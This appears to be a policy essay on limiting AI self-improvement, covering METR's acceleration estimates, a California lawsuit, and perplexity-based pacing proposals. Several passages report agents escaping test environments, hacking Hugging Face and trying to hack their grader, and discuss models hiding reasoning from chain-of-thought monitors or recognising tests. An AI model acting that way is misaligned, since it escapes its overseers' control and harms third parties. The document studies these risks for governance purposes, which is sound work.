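METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

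Data on unreleased models make it much harder to argue that capability jumped once, with the model Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could make that argument from public models alone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

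These figures depend heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that the figure may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and a model may improve quickly at those without getting much better at choosing which experiment to run.

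The redactions make the attribution to AI especially hard to check. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that might help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable motive. But Mowshowitz notes that it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the acceleration can continue. He infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. METR was more cautious, writing that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

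Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI-run research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared different curves against four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a kind of improvement that people could have produced without help from AI. METR had internal data that Epoch lacked, and its finding concerns a later period, but its 80% figure is still a judgment and doesn't come from an experiment that removed the AI tools and measured the difference.

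### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has reported larger changes than METR, but the two measured different things. Anthropic said its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, much of it written by its model Claude. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

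Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from the same figure how much more each researcher was achieving. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the output. Kwa assumed that code was still as good and as concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the gain could be much smaller.

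"Productivity" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain literally to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI help but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings as well as coding. The post calls so large a gain very unlikely, and says that if it were real, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

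The gap between these estimates depends partly on how much faster research work speeds up overall progress. AI assistance speeds up research work but does not by itself give a company more chips or data, as Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. Research also has diminishing returns, since people find the easiest ideas first. Linch concludes that to double overall progress, AI must have sped up research work by far more than double. If, for example, progress rises with the square root of research labor, doubling progress would take four times the labor, a gain that Redwood's author found implausible. So either returns diminish less steeply than that, AI has helped more than the author expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

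In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led. This measure is closer to RSI than lines of code are, but it depends on what the rating model counts as leading. An agent that chooses the next experiment and an agent that carries out a long list of instructions may leave similar records. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI that can do research and supports rules about such AI.

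Claude's leading 26% of the work cannot explain a doubling of progress on its own. If Claude did that part instantly, and people did the rest in sequence at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of METR's acceleration would then have to come from AI help with work that people still lead, or from better results in the part that Claude leads.

Forecasts based on the share are even less certain. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends on which curve is used. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% in February 2027. The last tasks may also be the hardest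 to automate, which would make both curves too steep.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, instead extended the trend in capability. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it would compound depends on the value of r. So far, progress may have accelerated largely because AI has taken over more of the research, which cannot continue once AI does all of it. Any further acceleration would have to come from better AI doing the same work faster, and the 2026 data cannot separate the two effects.

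### Where assistance ends and self-improvement begins

A limit on RSI needs a definition, but there is no sharp line between using AI as a research tool and having it do research autonomously. Anthropic divides its own history into stages. Until 2023, its staff wrote the code themselves. They then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. By mid-2026, agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, which Anthropic had not reached, agents would build and train the next model themselves.

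There is no obvious point in this sequence for a law to begin. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a program that loads training data is using AI to improve AI. So is a company whose agents propose an idea, test it overnight and add it to the next training run. The introduction to an Institute for Progress series on recursive self-improvement describes it broadly, as the use of AI to design better AI. A ban based on that definition would stop ordinary work at every leading developer. Anthropic's definition is too narrow, because a company could keep one person to approve each successor and say that its AI was not fully autonomous, even if that person no longer understood the research.

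A regulator could also look at results. Anthropic has a results-based threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and AI research done by AI could plausibly be the cause.

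The threshold includes numbers, but people with detailed knowledge of Anthropic still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

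By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. The benchmarks alone could not settle the matter, because the interval around the main estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

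The right baseline is also unclear. METR's main estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's engineers were already using coding agents during 2025. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may come from a different period. A regulator would have to fix the baseline rate in advance, or a company could dispute it each time progress sped up.

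Self-assessment has also had simpler problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the company's model. METR found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

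The possible thresholds give different answers about the same company.

| What the rule would count as RSI | Anthropic in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| People use AI to help design better AI | Already over the line |
| Capability improves twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Disputed |
| AI leads more than half of the research | Below the line in August, by the company's estimate |
| AI designs and develops its successor without people | Below the line, by the company's account |

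A company could also get around a limit on the share of research done by AI by having people formally approve decisions that AI had made. A limit on the pace of improvement is harder to avoid, but it would also restrict a company whose human researchers had a very good year, and it would take effect only after the acceleration had shown up in test scores. Requiring companies to record how much computing power their agents use for AI research, and which experiments people approved beforehand, would give a regulator something more concrete to inspect. These records would show how much work the agents did, but not how well anyone had understood that work.

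Safety research complicates any such rule. Brakel would lift the limit once researchers had made RSI safe, and AI could help with that research. But an agent that studies a model's internal workings may also discover a way to make training more efficient. A limit strict enough to prevent this would slow the safety research needed to lift it, while an exemption for safety research would give companies a reason to label more of their work as safety research.

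### The California lawsuit

Four nonprofits have asked a court to set limits instead. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

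The plaintiffs build much of their case on what the companies and their leaders have said. They allege that the defendants expect AI to soon begin improving itself without human intervention, starting a runaway process that people could not control or understand. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite incidents. In one, they allege, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not find out for days. Such an incident would be evidence of weak control over agents, but not of self-improvement.

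The plaintiffs ask for much more than a limit on self-improvement. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. A judge who thought the first request too broad could in principle grant only the second, which would come close to what Türk and Brakel propose. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

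If the judge granted the order, the companies would need to know what "autonomously" meant, since they could face penalties for disobeying. Anthropic could point out that people supervise the research that Claude leads. The plaintiffs could answer that an agent that chooses its own experiments for hours at a time is directing research, even if people read the results afterward. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, so a developer elsewhere could continue the same work.

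## The case for limiting measured capability instead of methods

A rule about capability avoids the argument over what counts as autonomous research. If companies agree that no model may pass a certain level until they can show adequate safeguards, it doesn't matter whether people or AI agents found the method that would take it there. Supporters describe this approach as pacing, meaning that developers would keep improving AI by any method they liked, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Many of the most prominent supporters run or work for the companies that would have to obey the limits.

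### The call for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and senior staff at Google. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

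The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet or name a limit. They turned to the government because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that companies should voluntarily start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The number of signatures shows that the worry is widespread inside the industry, but the request was so general that people who disagree about every later step could sign it. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed, and by December they were disagreeing in public about what to measure.

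Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident that the California plaintiffs also cite, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to hack the software that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

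Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models fail in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent them on alignment. A company that delayed its next model without moving anyone to safety work would gain very little.

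Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps settles how to measure the progress to be limited. Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete measure.

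### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki had also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). On 22 November, in "Perplexity and Intelligence", he suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and could then move on to the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central paragraph, which gives a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought as one example of a milestone.

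Pachocki thinks perplexity works as a benchmark no matter how much of the development AI has automated. It also captures improvements that a ceiling on computation would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computation alone. Tenobrus's reason is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic's figures support this. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A ceiling at that level would not have restricted those models.

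Eight days after Pachocki's post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out the wider aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

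Altman and Brockman also give a reason to keep limits even if alignment research succeeds. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". Pachocki's first limit would end when monitoring improved, but by Altman and Brockman's reasoning, some limit might have to remain for as long as AI could far exceed human understanding.

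Their essay leaves out most of what a working agreement would need. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say that acting alone hurt OpenAI competitively when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its parameters. Both companies set their own terms for these delays, and no rival had to match them.

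### From better prediction to new abilities

Pachocki's proposal is based on the claim that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI measures prediction by a model's loss on the company's own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

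If these are natural logarithms, e^(−loss) is the probability that the model typically gives to the right token. (More exactly, it is the geometric mean of those probabilities.)

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
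| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | 2.0 | Further abilities, of an unknown kind |

The rise from 37% to 47% between an early chatbot and a system that proves new theorems matters more than it looks, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small gains multiply. Over twenty tokens, a loss lower by 0.23 per token makes the actual passage about a hundred times (e^4.6) more probable.

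An average can also hide a large change in a few places. Most tokens in a computer program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that appeared on the line before, but predicting a few requires working out what the program does. Suppose one token in a hundred is difficult in this way, and a better model gives it a probability of 50% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.04 (0.01 × ln 50), about half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the model now gets the difficult tokens right half the time instead of almost never.

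This explains how a slightly lower loss can bring a new ability, but it gives no way to predict which ability will appear or at what loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki writes that he does not know which abilities will come next. The window from 0.70 to 0.68 is therefore an extrapolation from a few past surprises.

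There are also doubts about the curve itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact. Because the curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, he concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The models that solved new mathematical problems had therefore benefited from better pretraining as well as from post-training and reasoning, so their loss of 0.76 cannot fully explain their results.

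### The danger of larger pretraining

Developers have little control over what a model learns in pretraining, though this stage is sometimes treated as harmless because it only teaches the model to predict. In RL, developers choose the tasks, whereas in pretraining the model improves at whatever helps it predict the data, which might include finding flaws in software or guessing what a reader wants to hear. Safety testers look for the dangers they have thought of, and Pachocki concedes that developers may not be testing today for the abilities that will come next.

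Stronger predictors may also be harder to supervise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could defeat a monitor reading the chain of thought. A model that can solve problems without writing down its reasoning could leave a plan out of the chain of thought, and a model that can control what its written reasoning contains could write something innocent instead. Lower perplexity in the pretrained model, meaning better prediction of text, improved reasoning without a chain of thought. RL and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

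OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and a model that can hide its reasoning may not be doing so. Its researchers still concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover wants every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has done, the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning at each level of perplexity. Outsiders could then see how much each improvement in prediction reduces oversight.

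Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests and training as well, which would make good behavior in a test less informative. He proposes that developers stop at some level of loss until they have better ways to check a model, because the main existing methods get worse as loss falls. The argument applies to any improvement in prediction, whether it comes from more computing power or from better data and algorithms.

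### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. It runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim and is eager to work on common measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three faults with it as the basis for a limit.

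Loss does not register what a model gains from RL. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's capability index, the same combination of benchmark results that METR used in its assessment of the company. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets out the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
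| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 12 points below o3. A ban on models with loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

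The comparison is convincing about those models, but it may exaggerate the general point. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, which RL also teaches best, so o3's lead may be smaller in the general intelligence that Pachocki wants to limit. The OpenAI models in the table also come from years when the company's pretraining was not improving. Loss probably tracked capability better in 2026, when pretraining was improving again. The table also suggests that pretraining matters, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points.

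Kaplan's next objection is that a company could adjust its training to make a model's loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives an example. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test data would make the loss infinite.

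An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a company could raise the loss less obviously. Suppose it trained a model to give one token in every hundred a probability ten billion times too low. That would add 0.01 × ln 10^10, or 0.23, to the average loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.76 would score the same as GPT-3.5. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain models to bring out anything the company had suppressed. They admit that some cases would be unclear, because a company might have honest reasons for changing its tokens or training its models to predict several tokens at once.

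A limit on measured capability reverses the usual incentive to cheat. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, and researchers worry that test questions have leaked into the training data. Under a limit, a company gains by scoring badly, so it has good reason to keep the test data out of training and no reason to get the best performance from its model when inspectors test it.

Kaplan's last objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into RL, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). He thinks RL carries a greater risk of misalignment, partly because companies train on thousands of environments and some of them are flawed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. According to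 oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial and writes that there is still no solid science of alignment.

### What Pachocki had already conceded

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with measuring loss from Pachocki's original post. Companies' figures are hard to compare. Loss is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, because a developer cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Loss also leaves out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach, so nobody can tell how much improvement is still possible. Kaplan and Pachocki therefore agreed on Kaplan's main point. Kaplan also warned about gaming and a shift to RL, which were not on Pachocki's list.

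The problem of comparison looks the easiest to solve, because loss can be measured per character instead of per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 2,280 on the same file of 12,000 characters. If the first company's tokens average four characters, its model predicts 3,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76 per token. If the second company's tokens average three characters, its model predicts 4,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.57, well past the window that worries Pachocki. Both models have a loss of 0.19 per character.

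Several defenders of the proposal replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that Pachocki had not meant to offer a finished rule. Larsen and colleagues agree that a competent third party could prepare a shared test set without much trouble. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair to them.

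The omission of later training is harder to repair, because it turns a limit on capability into a limit on one method. Altman and Brockman describe a rule that caps capability and leaves developers free to choose their methods. A cap on pretraining loss alone would restrict larger and better pretraining but leave every other route to capability open. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a broader rule, though how broad would depend on what those measurements were.

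### When closing one route raises the risk

Kaplan's third objection applies to more than perplexity. When a rule restricts one way of improving AI, companies still have staff, chips and rivals, so they will look for the next best way. If that way is more dangerous, a partial restriction can leave everyone worse off than no restriction.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Let s be the amount of work that moves to another route for each unit that the rule prevents, and let r be the danger of a unit of work on that other route, compared with a unit on the restricted one. Each unit prevented removes one unit of risk and adds s × r units. Total risk therefore goes up only if

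s × r > 1

Suppose a cap on pretraining frees some computing power, and a company puts half of it into RL and uses the rest to serve customers. Then s is 0.5, and RL would have to be more than twice as dangerous per unit before the cap did net harm. If all the freed computing power went into RL, the cap would do net harm if RL were at all more dangerous per unit. The value of s could exceed 1 if RL were less efficient and the company were determined to keep up with a rival that ignored the cap. The formula is a simplification because it makes risk proportional to the work done, when the first dangerous model may matter more than all those before it.

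Researchers dispute the value of r for RL, but the loss figures offer some evidence about s. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed while the index rose by 22 points, so RL was able to make use of a great deal of effort even though pretraining hardly improved.

However, each route may make the other more productive. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points to evidence from open-source projects that RL works much better on models that have had more pretraining. If so, a cap on pretraining would also hold back RL, and additional RL would bring companies less and less. OpenAI's return to better pretraining with GPT-5.3 fits this account, although the company may instead have found better algorithms. Even if the account is right, the cap may come too late. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training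 alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems despite the cap.

The same reasoning counts against other partial bans. A limit on RL alone would shift effort back to pretraining, and so toward models that need less written reasoning. A limit on AI-run research would make larger training runs and human researchers more valuable. MIRI's draft treaty is less vulnerable to this objection because it caps both stages of training and restricts research as well, but covering all of these makes it extremely broad.

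Displaced work may also become harder for regulators to monitor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why large-scale pretraining has suited them. They can track the scarce chips and large amounts of energy it requires, and its results are roughly predictable from its inputs. If a rule shifted progress to other methods, regulators could lose some of that visibility, although large-scale RL also needs many chips.

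Work can also be displaced in time. During a cap, researchers can keep discovering better algorithms that their companies are not yet allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If training became three times as efficient during a one-year cap, a company that left the agreement could immediately get three times as much from its chips, and so could anyone who stole the methods. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained, and that it may never be released if governments lift the limits gradually.

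Larsen and colleagues still support even a simple cap on perplexity, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think the proposal is incomplete because it neglects post-training, but not harmful, since companies could extend the standard once it existed. That is a good reason to begin with an imperfect rule if s × r is below 1. If it is above 1, the rule does harm until someone extends it, and the companies that had invested most in RL would have the most to lose from an extension.

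One way to prevent substitution is to limit all the routes together. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the total computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss some that speeds up progress. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety work and some use by outside customers so that companies could put their remaining chips to good use. Like MIRI's ceiling, this proposal limits resources, but it covers research and experiments as well as individual training runs.

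### Measuring the finished system

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. 凤凰网 lists the others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall capability closes the gap in the table above, since o3 would have reached a limit on the index before GPT-4.5 did. If crossing any one limit were enough to stop a developer, it could not avoid the limits by shifting effort from pretraining to RL.

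MIRI objects to capability limits because someone must first build the model. That objection applies fully to tests of the finished system, but developers can check loss during pretraining. Loss could therefore be used to decide whether a training run may continue, and later tests could be used to decide what the company may do with the resulting model.

Kaplan links the later tests to Amodei's proposal that a company should wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones. Landymore reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. Two weeks is long enough to run existing tests, but rarely long enough to invent a new one if the model has an ability nobody expected.

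The ability to evade monitoring is closest to the reason for having limits. A rule based on it would allow a very capable model whose reasoning people could still follow, and would stop a weaker one that could conceal what it was doing. This ability may also be the hardest to measure, because a model good at hiding its reasoning might hide that ability too. METR's estimates of the speed-up in research at Anthropic alone varied far too widely to support a binding limit.

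Whatever the measure, someone must judge when the safeguards are adequate, as with the treaty and the limit on RSI. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, the first limit would either last indefinitely, like a ban, or be lifted on weak evidence under commercial pressure. Pachocki's milestone is more modest than a proof of safety, since it requires only a better way to monitor models. Researchers could test a new monitor by training models to misbehave in known ways and counting how often the monitor detected the misbehavior. They would still have to guess how well it would work on a model more capable than any they had tested.

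## The case against sorting and avoiding routes

Any limit on AI development requires someone to decide when developers may go further. Opponents of limits would avoid that decision by leaving every route open, for different reasons. Some would regulate only how people use AI, some want the United States to stay ahead of China, and others would rather prepare society for powerful AI than hold it back. Some people who want stricter limits also object that a list of dangerous routes would make all the others look safe.

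### Rules for finished systems and their uses

A training method harms nobody until it produces a system that does something harmful, so many people would apply the rules at that point instead. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued this in 2024, during the dispute over a California bill on frontier models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, governments should regulate harmful applications such as the bomb rather than the underlying technology.

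Training methods are also a poor guide to harm. RL has produced harmless programs that play Go, while a model trained only by permitted methods might help someone make a pathogen. Rules about use may be easier to agree on. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, as the most feasible international agreement. He puts testing models before release second and a speed limit on self-improvement third.

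But rules about use work only if a person chooses how the model is used. Hacking was already illegal when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no user had chosen to hack anyone. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore wants embedded evaluators to assess the training process as well as the finished model.

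Evaluators also need to know how a developer trained a model in order to interpret its test results. Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, and a safety test passes 95% of the well-behaved models but only 20% of the misaligned ones. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. Now suppose the developers trained their models on tasks that resemble the test, so that 90% of the misaligned ones pass too. A model that passes now has almost a 10% chance of being misaligned, which is barely lower than before the test.

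This is a good reason to make developers disclose their methods, even under a law that concerns only finished systems. It does not show that any method should be illegal.

### Too little evidence for a ranking

To rank two training methods by danger, researchers would have to compare equally capable models trained with each. They cannot do that well without a reliable way to measure how dangerous even a single model is.

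*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Even forecasts a few months ahead are unreliable, because nobody knows whether self-improvement will suddenly produce systems that could overpower a state. An opponent of ranking training methods by risk could conclude that an official list of dangerous methods would give legal force to guesses.

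Cotra uses the same facts to argue for transparency, without opposing limits. Cotra thinks companies should keep slowing down on their own whenever safety requires it, and could do more of this. A lasting reduction in risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and internationally. Cotra objects that people are already discussing how to verify companies' commitments while the companies' claims are still too vague to verify.

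Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first. The investigators would form hypotheses about risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. They would publish as much of their evidence as they could so that readers could judge it. Rival companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they learn from each other's safety work mainly through publication. Publication would also let outside scientists, who have much less to gain from speed than company employees do, help set the standards. It would also expose evaluators who were too friendly to the companies they examined.

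Cotra's employer, METR, has tried to work this way. Its report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but not its prompts or code. But an evaluator can publish only what the company allows. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, appeared with redactions six weeks after Cotra's essay.

The lack of evidence is a strong argument against writing a detailed, permanent ranking into law, but a weaker one for treating all methods alike, since nobody has shown that they are equally dangerous either. A short, provisional list of suspect methods, with a duty to report on their use, would help produce the evidence needed to correct the list.

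### One method with good and bad uses

Another objection is that avoiding a risky training method could also mean losing its safety benefits. In a reply to OpenAI, Kaplan warns that RL may be the more dangerous path, but also says that models learn to be honest and harmless at this stage. Kaplan does not use this objection to oppose limits.

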